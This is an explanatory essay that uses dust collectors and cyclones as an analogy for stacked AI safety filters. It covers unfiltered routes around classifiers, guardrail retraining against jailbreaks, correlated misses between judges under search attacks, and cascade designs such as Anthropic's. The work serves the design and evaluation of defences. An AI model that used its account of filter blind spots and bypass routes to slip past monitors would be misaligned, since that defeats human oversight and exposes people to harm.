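In AI, the counterpart to a leak is traffic that no filter checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, none of which better classifiers would have affected.

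The formula also applies to AI filters if s is the share of harmful requests that take the uncovered route. Dust is mixed through the gas, so 0.5% of the gas carries about 0.5% of the dust, but harmful requests aren't spread evenly over a company's products, so counting exchanges doesn't measure s. Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, allow a more complete bypass because anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer without the developer's filters.

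Pressure gauges are poor at detecting torn bags because a few holes barely change the pressure drop across the filter. Plants instead monitor the gas after it leaves the filter. EPA's *Fabric Filter Bag Leak Detection Guidance* (1997) describes a metal probe in the outlet duct. Particles that strike the probe transfer electric charge, producing a current that is roughly proportional to the flow of dust and can be as small as a tenth of a trillionth of an ampere. All bags let some dust through, which sets a baseline, and each cleaning causes a brief spike. A lasting rise above the baseline suggests a leak. The probe misses the very smallest particles because they flow around it with the gas.

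The probe works because the gas that passes through the cloth and the gas that leaks through holes end up in the same duct. A developer can similarly check a sample of all the exchanges on its servers afterwards, including those exempt from filtering. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards, alongside classifiers that run in real time. Rerunning the usual classifier on the sample would reveal a product the filter doesn't cover, but finding what the classifier misses requires a different check. Neither check works for downloaded models, because their exchanges don't all pass through one place.

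### Retraining as a dust cake

By analogy with the dust cake, we might hope that whatever a text filter catches makes it better at catching more. Developers already retrain filters on attacks. In 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed "rapid response", in which a language model writes variants of a newly found jailbreak and the developer trains the filter on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's safeguards among the systems that use rapid response.

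The most detailed evidence on repeated updates comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which follows the security company Sangfor's guardrail through six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026. Each round dealt with a threat that the previous version had let through. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall with both misses and false alarms and reach 100 for a perfect filter. The middle column gives the score on each threat just before the guardrail trained on it.

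| Threat, in order of training | Original guardrail | After updates for earlier threats | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | (first update) | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

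For the last five threats, the updates for earlier threats raised the guardrail's score by about 7 points on average, and the update for the threat itself raised it by another 36. A dust cake, by contrast, helps catch whatever dust comes next. The updates did help against other versions of the same trick. After the guardrail was trained on role-play from its own traffic, its score on a published role-play attack rose from 88.6 to 98.0.

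New attacks aren't always so hard to stop. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts parts of the language model itself. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when its training also included two families of jailbreak. Because it isn't an output filter, this result shows only that some defences generalise well to new disguises. Several of Sangfor's threats involved new subjects, which may be a harder test.

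Retraining can also make a filter worse at tasks it already handled. Sangfor limited this by training each version afresh on all the examples it had kept, and by requiring further work on any version whose score on an earlier threat fell by more than 5 points. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the original, though intermediate versions dipped by up to about 3 points. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *AdaptiveGuard* that a small guardrail's median score on its original kind of data was 85% after updates for new attacks, and varied by only 0.4% during those updates.

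Leaving a filter unchanged while the model behind it changes can cause a worse regression. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that read a model's activations. After one model update, an unchanged probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its threshold was now too low. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine main comparisons of the study's first phase.

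Particles build a dust cake by sticking, and nobody has to recognise them as dust. The most fundamental difference is that a text filter learns from an example only if a person or program has labelled it harmful or harmless.

The closest AI equivalent of a dust cake is a filter that retrains on its own verdicts. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this on ten months of chatbot requests from 2023. People labelled the first month of requests, and then each week the detector labelled the new requests itself and retrained on them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a detector retrained on human labels, while one that was never retrained caught 95.8%. But the benefit depended on how much data people labelled at the start. When they labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%,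 slightly less than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

Self-training also depended on attacks changing slowly. The self-trained detector was tested on two families of machine-generated attack absent from its training, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. Self-labelling can make such gaps worse, because a missed jailbreak enters the training data marked as harmless. Fabric filters differ here, because a particle that slips through the dust cake does not damage the cake in a comparable way.

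Companies therefore keep people involved in updating their filters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system where new attacks prompt an investigation but never change the filter automatically. A stronger model labels the traffic without seeing the guardrail's decisions, and a separate review settles any disagreements between the model and the guardrail. At Sangfor, staff confirm each new threat before retraining begins, partly to keep attackers from feeding the system bad examples. They spend about two hours on each threat, and the whole round takes 16 to 24 hours.

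That delay limits how closely retraining can match a fabric filter's constant outlet concentration. To find harmful subjects that nobody has named yet, Sangfor's system groups unusual conversations and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. Suppose that every harmful request of a new kind gets through and joins the group, and that the fix takes 16 hours after the group reaches 30. About 46 requests get through before the update if they arrive at one an hour, and about 1,630 if they arrive at 100 an hour.

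## When adding a second filter multiplies protection

If one filter misses 10% of harmful answers and a second also misses 10%, multiplying the two rates gives 1% getting past both. That is correct only if the second filter also misses 10% of the harmful answers that got past the first. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard.

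In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply this multiplication to invented rates for users who try to override an assistant's instructions. If the model resists 60% of the attempts, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, succeed. They warn that layers tend to fail together if they are built from the same family of models or share a language they can't read. More than 6% would then succeed, but the three rates alone aren't enough to calculate how many more. The effect of overlap is easier to calculate for dust collectors, because engineers can measure how much of each particle size a collector catches.

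### Two cyclones in a row

In the single-cyclone example, 33.1% of the dust escaped. If the plant adds a second, identical cyclone running under the same conditions, multiplying the averages (0.331 × 0.331) suggests that 11.0% of the dust will escape both.

But penetrations multiply only for particles of the same size:

| Size (micrometres) | Share of incoming dust | Passes one cyclone | Passes both | Escaping dust, as a share of all incoming dust |
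|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 15% | 2.25% | 1.35% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 91% | 82.8% | 8.3% |

The last column adds up to 17.1%, more than one and a half times the estimate from the averages. The second cyclone works as well as the first at every particle size, but it receives finer dust, so it catches only 48% of what reaches it, compared with 66.9% for the first. A third identical cyclone would catch 33% of what reached it. The three together would let through 11.5%, still slightly more than the averages predict for two.

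### The covariance rule

A short formula gives the size of the error. Let w(s) be the share of incoming dust at size s, p₁(s) and p₂(s) the penetrations of the two collectors at that size, and P₁ and P₂ their averages over all the incoming dust. Assume that among particles of one size, those that pass the first collector are no more or less likely than the others to pass the second. Then

joint penetration = sum over sizes of w(s) × p₁(s) × p₂(s)

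Now write each penetration as its average plus a deviation, so that p₁(s) = P₁ + d₁(s) and p₂(s) = P₂ + d₂(s). Multiplying these out gives four terms. Two of them contain a single deviation, and they disappear from the sum because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

joint penetration = P₁ × P₂ + sum over sizes of w(s) × d₁(s) × d₂(s)

The second part is the *covariance* of the two penetrations across particle sizes. It is positive when the sizes that easily pass one collector also tend to pass the other. For identical collectors, it equals the variance of the penetration, which can't be negative. In the two-cyclone example, it is 6.2 percentage points, the difference between 17.1% and 11.0% before those figures were rounded.

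If the second collector has the same penetration at every size, all its deviations are zero and so is the covariance. A baghouse comes much closer to this than a cyclone does. If it let through 0.2% of the dust at each of the three sizes, the pair would emit 0.331 × 0.002, or 0.066%, just as multiplication predicts. (This treats the baghouse's penetration as fixed, although in practice it changes with the dust load.)

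When the second stage is very efficient, multiplication can give a large relative error even if the efficiency curve looks nearly flat. Suppose the baghouse catches 99.9% of the two coarser sizes and 99% of the finest. The covariance is only about 0.05 percentage points, yet the pair emits 0.115% of the dust where multiplication predicts 0.063%, a larger relative error than with the two cyclones. The error arises because the baghouse lets through ten times as large a share of the finest dust as of the coarser sizes, and the first stage leaves mostly fine dust. For a filter that guards against rare but serious harm, the relative error matters more than the absolute error.

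The covariance can also be negative if the second collector is best at catching the particle sizes the first one misses. The pair then lets through less dust than multiplication predicts.

### The same rule for software

Engineers met this problem in software decades ago. One way to make a critical program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately and run all the versions together, in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of versions that programmers might write to one specification. They let θ(x) stand for the share of those versions that fail on the input x. If two versions are chosen at random,

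probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This is the formula for two identical cyclones, with inputs in place of particles and θ in place of penetration. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input. Two teams that work in complete isolation can therefore still fail together more often than chance would suggest, because some inputs are harder for both.

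Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and a covariance replaces the variance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that a pair with negative covariance would be more reliable than an independent pair, and that Eckhardt and Lee's case is the worst possible. A covariance cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two variances, so if two methods have equally uneven difficulty curves, using both can't be worse than using one of them twice.

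The theory doesn't determine how large the covariance is in any particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this work in *Modelling software design diversity*, and they call the assumption of independence untenable and the actual dependence hard to assess. In 2026, two groups tried to assess it for AI safeguards.

### Judges and rules on the same dangerous actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang tested five filters on the same 560 actions, all of which a filter should block. The actions came from the internal, independent and external corpora. The filters were the pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Nobody reworded the actions to get past the filters, so the results describe overlap on a fixed set of cases, not under attack.

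Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1.1% for actions missed by both, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, so the same calculation gives 1.4% for the rules paired with one of those judges. That pair missed 7 actions, or 1.3%.

These figures show how well each second filter did on what the first one let through, which can be set beside the second cyclone:

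| First stage | Second stage | Second stage's catch rate on everything | Its catch rate on what the first stage missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone | Identical cyclone | 67% | 48% |
| Judge | Another judge | 89% | 51% |
| Judge | Rules | 87% | 88% |

The second judge caught about half of the dangerous actions that the first judge missed. A filter that missed 49% of all dangerous actions would have caught about as many of them if its misses were independent of the first judge's.

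Yang summarises such overlaps with a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled so that it equals 1 when two filters miss exactly the same items and 0 when their misses are unrelated. With m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates,

correlation = (joint miss rate − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

For the two judges above, it is 0.43. The median was 0.34 over all six pairs of judges and almost exactly zero over the four pairs that combined rules with a judge.

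Yang also asks how many independent filters would give the same protection as the pair:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(m₁m₂))

If two filters' miss rates multiply, the pair counts as 2 filters. By this measure, the two identical cyclones in the dust example count as 1.6. Yang's pairs of judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6, and the rules paired with a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. Pairing judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added the DeepSeek judge on two of the three corpora, its pairs with the other judges counted as 1.3 to 1.4, close to the figures for pairs from a single company.

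The difference between pairing two judges and pairing a judge with the rules seems fairly robust. Yang reran the Anthropic judges with the model versions fixed. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 because the rerun used an older version, and another's rose from 59 to 72. The misses of paired judges still overlapped heavily, and the rules still shared few misses with any judge.

Another of Yang's tests shows why a filter's own miss rate is a poor guide to its value in a stack. For each possible trio of judges, Yang counted the actions that the trio missed but an added filter blocked. Summed over the four trios, the rules caught 86 such actions and the fourth judge caught 22. Adding the extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, yet the total stayed at 86. On the external corpus, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the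 new rules caught. Similarly, improving a cyclone's capture of coarse dust doesn't reduce a plant's emissions if the next collector already catches all of that dust. Yang cautions that this result comes from a single set of rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions.

The counts of 86 and 22 treat an action sent to a human reviewer as not stopped, while the joint miss rates above treat it as caught. The OpenAI judge sent 47 dangerous actions for review, and its miss rate is 1.4% if somebody reviews them and 9.8% if nobody does. If actions sent for review count as caught, the rules' advantage over a fourth judge shrinks to 31 against 21.

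### How far the result for mixed pairs reaches

The rules and the judges shared only seven misses, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang's formal tests did not establish that the two fail independently.

Pooling the three corpora also makes the mixed pairs look better. When Yang compared actions within the same corpus, the odds that a judge missed an action were between 1.7 and 4 times as high if the rules had missed it too. None of the four ratios was statistically significant, but all pointed towards some overlap. The overlap mostly disappears in the pooled data because the rules did worst on the external corpus, where the three Anthropic judges did better than elsewhere. The negative covariance between corpora therefore offsets the positive covariance within them. This offset is a real benefit of combining filters with different strengths,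 but it depends on the mix of harmful actions.

The external corpus also shows that independence alone isn't enough. The rules missed 52.9% of its dangerous actions, so as a second stage they could stop only about half of what a judge let through. All 12 of Yang's comparisons between a mixed pair and a pair of judges significantly favoured the mixed pair on the independent corpus, but only 1 did on the external corpus, where the pair of judges leaked less in 9.

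The corpora discussed so far all come from the project that built the rules. On RedCode-Exec, the benchmark from another team, the advantage of mixed pairs shrank. Yang rescaled the overlap so that 0 means as much overlap as the miss rates allow and 1 means independence. Mixed pairs scored between 0.86 and 1.10 on the project's own corpora. On RedCode-Exec they scored only 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules were still a better partner for a judge than a second judge was, but the mixed pairs were about halfway between maximum overlap and independence.

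### Seven safeguards under attack

A real attacker looks for wording that passes the filters. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) includes such an attacker in its tests. The results below come from a revised version of the paper, titled *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

The study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and again on Llama-2-7b-chat from the same year. Two safeguards check the request for improbable or unusual wording, two are probes, and one adds a prompt that encourages the model to refuse. Another makes several slightly altered copies of the request and returns a response from the majority, and the last is a guard model that checks both the request and the answer. Only the guard model is fully an output filter, so the study is less direct evidence about output filters than Yang's work is about filters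 for actions.

For each of 100 harmful requests, a search program tried hundreds of wordings to find one that would pass the safeguard and make the model comply. Another language model graded the answers. Alotaibi and colleagues ran this attack three times against each safeguard and three times against the model with no added safeguard. They then measured three things that people often conflate when they say safeguards fail together.

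Vulnerability to the same requests measures whether the search, attacking each safeguard separately, succeeds on the same harmful requests, usually with different wordings. As a control, pairs of attack runs on the undefended model had a mean correlation of 0.620. The 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard had a mean correlation of 0.585. None exceeded the control mean by more than 0.026, while the control varied by 0.094 from one pair of runs to another. The correlation between safeguards therefore couldn't be distinguished from the correlation between repeats of the same attack with no safeguard, so the 0.585 alone doesn't establish a substantial shared weakness.

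Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests, because the model is more easily made to answer some than others, whatever defense is in place. When Alotaibi and colleagues adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the mean correlation fell to 0.171.

This doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently, and I would not expect the comparison to reveal much about good filters.

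Five of the six safeguards, all except the guard, left the attack's success rate at 72% to 75%, compared with 74% for the undefended model. Attacking two safeguards that stop almost nothing amounts to attacking the undefended model twice, so one would expect a correlation close to the control. The control was still worth adding, because the first version of the paper had no repeated runs and reported positive correlations in all 15 pairs as evidence that the layers don't fail independently.

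In a working stack, every filter checks the same text, which is the case the multiplication rule describes. Alotaibi and colleagues tested each safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. One wording filter and one probe blocked none of them, so they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the undefended model. A correlation between filters therefore reveals little about shared blind spots unless the test also shows how each filter differs from no filter.

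Finally, the team used the search to attack the safeguards working together. Without the guard, the other six let through 57.3% of the requests. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so adding the other five reduced leakage by about 7 percentage points. With the guard included, the stack let through 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the four pairs that the team assembled and attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

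Alotaibi and colleagues compared these results with an estimate that a developer could make without building the stack, by counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard separately. For the six safeguards this gave 47.3%, which is 10 points too low, and they attribute the gap to interactions between the layers. Luck in the search could explain much of it. Two attacks on the undefended model, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on about

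0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. The second run would appear to add 7 points of protection with no safeguard present. For three of the four pairs, the estimates were 65% to 67% and the assembled pairs let through 72% to 76%, so luck alone could account for a gap of about that size. Either way, the developer's shortcut makes the stack look safer than it is.

### Difficulty or similar mechanisms

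The two studies disagree about how much shared failure comes from difficult items, and each also disagrees with itself when the method changes:

| Study and test | Share put down to difficulty |
|---|---|
| Yang, pairs of judges, with difficulty scored by the other judges | 54% or 62% |
| Yang, pairs of judges, with difficulty scored by the other judges and the rules | 32% or 48% |
| Alotaibi and colleagues, Vicuna | 71% or 83% |
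| Alotaibi and colleagues, Vicuna, with a language model rewriting the prompts | 48% |
| Alotaibi and colleagues, Llama-2 | 34% |

Yang's two figures in each row differ in whether they count human review as a catch, and the two figures for Vicuna come from different statistical methods. The studies also measure slightly different things. Yang breaks down the amount by which the rate of joint misses exceeds the product of the filters' separate miss rates, while Alotaibi and colleagues mostly report how far the correlation falls.

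Covariance between filters' misses has the same effect on the joint miss rate whatever its cause, but the cause matters when a developer chooses the next filter. A new mechanism will help little with harmful items that are hard for every kind of filter, but if judges share misses because they work alike, replacing one of them with a different kind of filter should help a lot.

Neither way of scoring difficulty separates these cleanly. When the scores come from other judges, they count a weakness specific to judges as difficulty. Adding the rules to the panel doesn't solve this, because the rules don't predict well what judges find hard. Alotaibi and colleagues avoid this problem by basing difficulty on the undefended model, but their score measures how readily the model gives a harmful answer, not how hard that answer is for a filter to recognise.

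Comparing different kinds of pairs on the same items is more informative. If difficulty were common to all filters, the rules would share the judges' misses about as much as the judges share each other's. They shared far fewer on the project's corpora, which suggests that similar mechanisms explain much of the judges' overlap. On RedCode-Exec they shared more. After Yang adjusted for difficulty there, two of the three mixed pairs had no detectable overlap left, while the judges' misses remained linked. Most likely, some items are hard for both kinds of filter, judges share further weaknesses, and the balance between these two causes varies with the material.

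Nobody has identified those common weaknesses. Yang tested one candidate, disguises such as encoded commands, and found that judges missed disguised actions together less often than undisguised ones of similar difficulty. However, the test for encoded commands included at most three shared misses. Alotaibi and colleagues expected the cause to be the model that all their safeguards surround, but their experiment couldn't confirm it. They suggest testing this by strengthening the model's own safety training while leaving the safeguards unchanged. If the model is responsible, the correlations should fall.

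### Choosing the second filter

Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a safeguard that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They were writing about methods of training AI systems, but Yang's figures support the same advice for filters, within limits. After the first judge, a second filter with unrelated misses would catch more than another judge as long as it missed less than 49% of dangerous actions. The rules met that standard easily on two corpora and narrowly failed it on the external one. A developer therefore needs a second filter that works differently from the first and is reasonably good at catching the kind of harm in question.

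Different filters also tend to raise different false alarms. If either filter can block an answer, then with f₁ and f₂ for the two false-alarm rates,

combined false-alarm rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − covariance

The covariance is subtracted when calculating how often at least one filter wrongly blocks a harmless answer. Two similar filters that wrongly block the same harmless answers therefore block fewer in total than two filters that each block different ones, so the diversity that reduces misses can also increase refusals.

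Tested separately on 100 harmless prompts, the seven safeguards on Vicuna refused 60 between them, compared with about 81 if their refusals had been unrelated, because they tended to refuse the same prompts. But when stacked, they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Filters that only read a finished answer shouldn't interact in this way.

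Yang recommends choosing filters by mechanism and then measuring the whole stack, and Alotaibi and colleagues also advise against predicting a stack's performance from tests of its parts. When the filters are good, measuring the stack takes many harmful examples. To show with 95% confidence that two filters together miss fewer than 0.1% of harmful answers, a developer would have to test about 3,000 harmful answers and find none that both filters miss.

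## What a cheap first stage is for

Plants install a cyclone upstream of a baghouse mainly to protect the bags. It does little to reduce the dust that gets through them, because the particles that bags are worst at catching are far too fine for a cyclone.

### What the cyclone does for the baghouse

Turner and colleagues describe plants adding a cyclone when a substantial part of the dust is coarser than about 20 micrometres. The bags then have less dust to hold and shed, so they need fewer pulses of compressed air and last longer. Other reasons, according to Powder & Bulk Solids' *Using a Cyclonic Dust Collector as a Filter Pre-Treatment*, are the price of replacement bags and the trouble that heat, moisture and large volumes of dust cause for filter fabrics. A cyclone also removes most of the dust that absorbs moisture before it can clog the baghouse, according to Cement Americas' *In the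 Bag* (2019).

Bags can also burn, and lecture slides from the University of Padua list fire and explosion among the drawbacks of fabric filters. In continuous service, cotton bags tolerate only about 80°C and polyester bags about 135°C, so a glowing ember can damage either. Embers tend to be coarse, so a cyclone should catch many of them. It protects less against explosions of fine dust, because much of that dust passes through it.

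Coarse grit wears down whatever it hits. Sierpien and colleagues describe a US Army test that fed dust to a diesel engine through an inertial precleaner for 200 hours. The precleaner adequately protected the turbocharger's compressor wheel. But in a later test of a similar system, the pressure drop across the filter behind the precleaner rose faster than the self-cleaning mechanism could reduce it, and the investigators had not yet found the cause.

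A cyclone may also lower the plant's final emissions, but this is less clear. Cement Americas gives an example in which 200 pounds of dust arrive each hour, half of it coarser than 20 micrometres and half between 5 and 20. On its own, a baghouse with 99% efficiency emits 2 pounds an hour. If a cyclone first removes 99% of the coarse half and 33% of the finer half, 68 pounds reach the baghouse and it emits 0.68 pounds.

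This assumes the baghouse still catches 99% of a lighter and finer load. If its outlet concentration stays nearly constant, as EPA says it does, the plant still emits about 2 pounds an hour and the baghouse's efficiency drops to 97%.

Tests on engine air filters show that such a drop can happen. In *Experimental Research of Fibrous Materials for Two-Stage Filtration of the Intake Air*, Dziubak, Bąkała and colleagues (2021) tested a new cellulose cartridge with and without a cyclone in front. After the first dose of dust, the cartridge had caught 93.9% of what reached it when used alone, but only 53.6% when used behind the cyclone. The cyclone removed about 80% of the dust, so of every 100 grams entering, about 6 grams got through the cartridge alone and about 9 got through the cyclone and cartridge together. The difference disappeared as dust built up, and the cartridge eventually caught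 more than 99.5% in both arrangements. These cartridges are disposable and start with no dust cake, so the effect is probably smaller in a baghouse, though a baghouse always has some freshly cleaned bags.

### Less dust, but a denser cake

The cyclone also changes how quickly the filter clogs. *Experimental Study of a PowerCore Filter Bed Operating in a Two-Stage System* (2023), from the Military University of Technology in Warsaw, measured this for another paper engine filter. Each run ended when the pressure drop across the filter reached 3 kilopascals, or about 12 inches of water. Without a cyclone, the filter held 434 grams of dust per square metre at that point. Behind a cyclone that caught 85% of the dust, it held 219 grams. Each gram of the finer dust that got past the cyclone added about twice as much resistance.

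The cyclone was still well worth having. The filter alone reached its limit after 68.5 grams of dust had entered, while the two stages together took in 202.7 grams before reaching it. Dziubak and colleagues found much the same with three other materials, which held only a quarter to a half as much dust behind a cyclone as they did without one. Their cellulose cartridge still ran about three times as long with the cyclone.

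Both studies explain the extra resistance by picturing the dust as equal spheres stacked in a cubic grid. A cube of side d around each sphere contains an empty volume of

d³ × (1 − π/6)

A sphere that just fits inside a cube leaves 48% of the cube empty, whatever the sphere's size. Halving the diameter leaves the total empty space unchanged but divides it into eight times as many gaps, each an eighth as large. The air has to move through narrower channels and past twice as much surface. Real dust packs less regularly, and Turner and colleagues note that fine particles of similar size form a denser cake than fine particles mixed with coarse ones. This is another reason that removing the coarse dust raises the resistance of what remains.

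The net benefit depends on how much dust the cyclone removes and how much worse the remainder is. If p is the cyclone's penetration and r is the resistance per gram behind the cyclone divided by the resistance per gram without it, then

running time with cyclone / running time without = 1 / (p × r)

With p at 0.15 and r at 2, the filter should last 3.3 times as long, close to the measured factor of 3. An engineer who ignored r would expect it to last nearly seven times as long. For a truck on a moderately dusty road, the Warsaw study calculates that this mistake would raise the predicted distance between filter changes from about 160,000 kilometres to 324,000. A cyclone that caught half of the dust and doubled the resistance of the rest would not make the filter last any longer.

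A cyclone doesn't allow a much smaller baghouse either, because the volume of gas stays the same. Turner and colleagues give a formula for pulse-jet units in which the permissible speed of the gas through the cloth is proportional to

L^(−0.0602) × (0.7471 + 0.0853 ln D)

where L is the dust load and D is the average particle diameter in micrometres. In the earlier example with three particle sizes, the cyclone cut the load to 33.1% and the average diameter from 36.8 micrometres to 24.9. The lighter load allows the gas to move about 7% faster and the finer dust takes back about 3%, so the plant saves only about 3% of the cloth.

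A cyclone is cheap to buy and maintain but not always cheap to run, because it adds its own pressure drop. At the 4.5 inches of water in Richards's example, moving 50 cubic metres of gas per second through the cyclone takes another 56 kilowatts, about as much as the baghouse needs.

### Blocking in series and escalation

An escalation cascade also spares an expensive second stage, but its second stage receives only what the first one flags. A particle escapes a dust train only by getting past both collectors. A harmful answer escapes a cascade if the first check releases it, or if the first check flags it and the second clears it. If the misses are unrelated, two filters that can each block an answer have a joint miss rate of m₁ × m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are their separate miss rates. For a cascade,

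miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

False alarms follow the opposite pattern, since a cascade refuses a harmless answer only if both checks flag it. If the false alarms are also unrelated, the earlier formula for two blocking filters applies with a covariance of zero. For a cascade,

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the filters' separate false-alarm rates.

Suppose that the first filter misses 2% of harmful answers and the second misses 5%, and that their false-alarm rates are 5% and 1%:

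| Arrangement | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers refused |
|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 2% | 5% |
| Second filter alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either filter can block | 0.1% | 5.95% |
| First escalates, second decides | 6.9% | 0.05% |

The cascade misses 69 times as many harmful answers as the same two filters blocking in series, and more than either filter alone, but it refuses less than a hundredth as many harmless ones.

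Shared misses weaken two filters in series, but they reduce a cascade's total misses, because an answer that both filters would miss counts only once. If the second filter missed everything the first one missed, the cascade would miss 5% instead of 6.9%. Shared false alarms, however, hurt a cascade. In the worst case, the second filter would wrongly flag only answers that the first had already flagged, and the cascade would refuse 1% of harmless answers, 20 times the rate in the table. A developer building a cascade should therefore look for a second filter that raises false alarms on different answers from the first.

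The table slightly understates how well cascades can work because it keeps each filter's settings fixed. Escalation doesn't refuse anybody, so the developer can lower the first check's threshold until that check misses very little. The second check then receives only a small part of the harmless traffic, so the developer can lower its threshold too.

This would not work for dust, which is spread throughout the gas. A plant that sent only 5.5% of the gas from its cyclone to the baghouse would release about 94.5% of the remaining dust untreated. A cascade depends on the first check identifying which exchanges need a closer look.

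### Anthropic's two cascades

The average cost of a cascade per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two cascades that Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the earlier one, the two stages were separate language models, and the first used about a third as much computation as the second. Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. With c₁ at 1/3, c₂ at 1 and e at 0.1, the formula puts the first stage's share of the computation at about 77%, which matches the paper's figure. The system used 5.4 times less computation than a single exchange classifier, but a more efficient second-stage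 model would have given a threefold saving without a cascade. Escalating fewer exchanges could have saved at most another 23%, so to save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less computation.

Another way to save compute in the first stage is to give it an easier task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites a system at OpenAI in which a fast first classifier determines only whether a conversation is about biology. Checks that need more compute then screen the biology conversations for harm.

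Anthropic's production version uses a probe as its first stage. The paper estimates how much computation this saves using Google's open Gemma 3 models. For each token, or fragment of a word, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Because the probe needs so little computation, nearly all the filtering computation goes to the exchanges it escalates, which were about 5.5% of traffic.

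A probe that checks an answer as the model writes it can raise a false alarm at any token. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of raising one, the probe would flag about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Anthropic reduces this problem by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token has little effect. Its training method also gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful, so the probe doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

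The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. For an escalated exchange, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so a very high score from the probe can lead to a refusal even when the classifier is unconvinced. This helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe and the classifier agreed less about which exchanges looked most harmful than two separate classifiers did. Combining their scores let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Anthropic chose the best weights on the same test data, which flatters the result slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

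The table compares the cascades with the single exchange classifier. An attack counts as serious here if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation | Real traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 100% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 18.5% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
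| Production cascade with probe | 2.3% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The production cascade needs over 40 times less computation than the single classifier, but it isn't clearly harder to break than the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The tests also differ because the two cascades guarded different Claude models.

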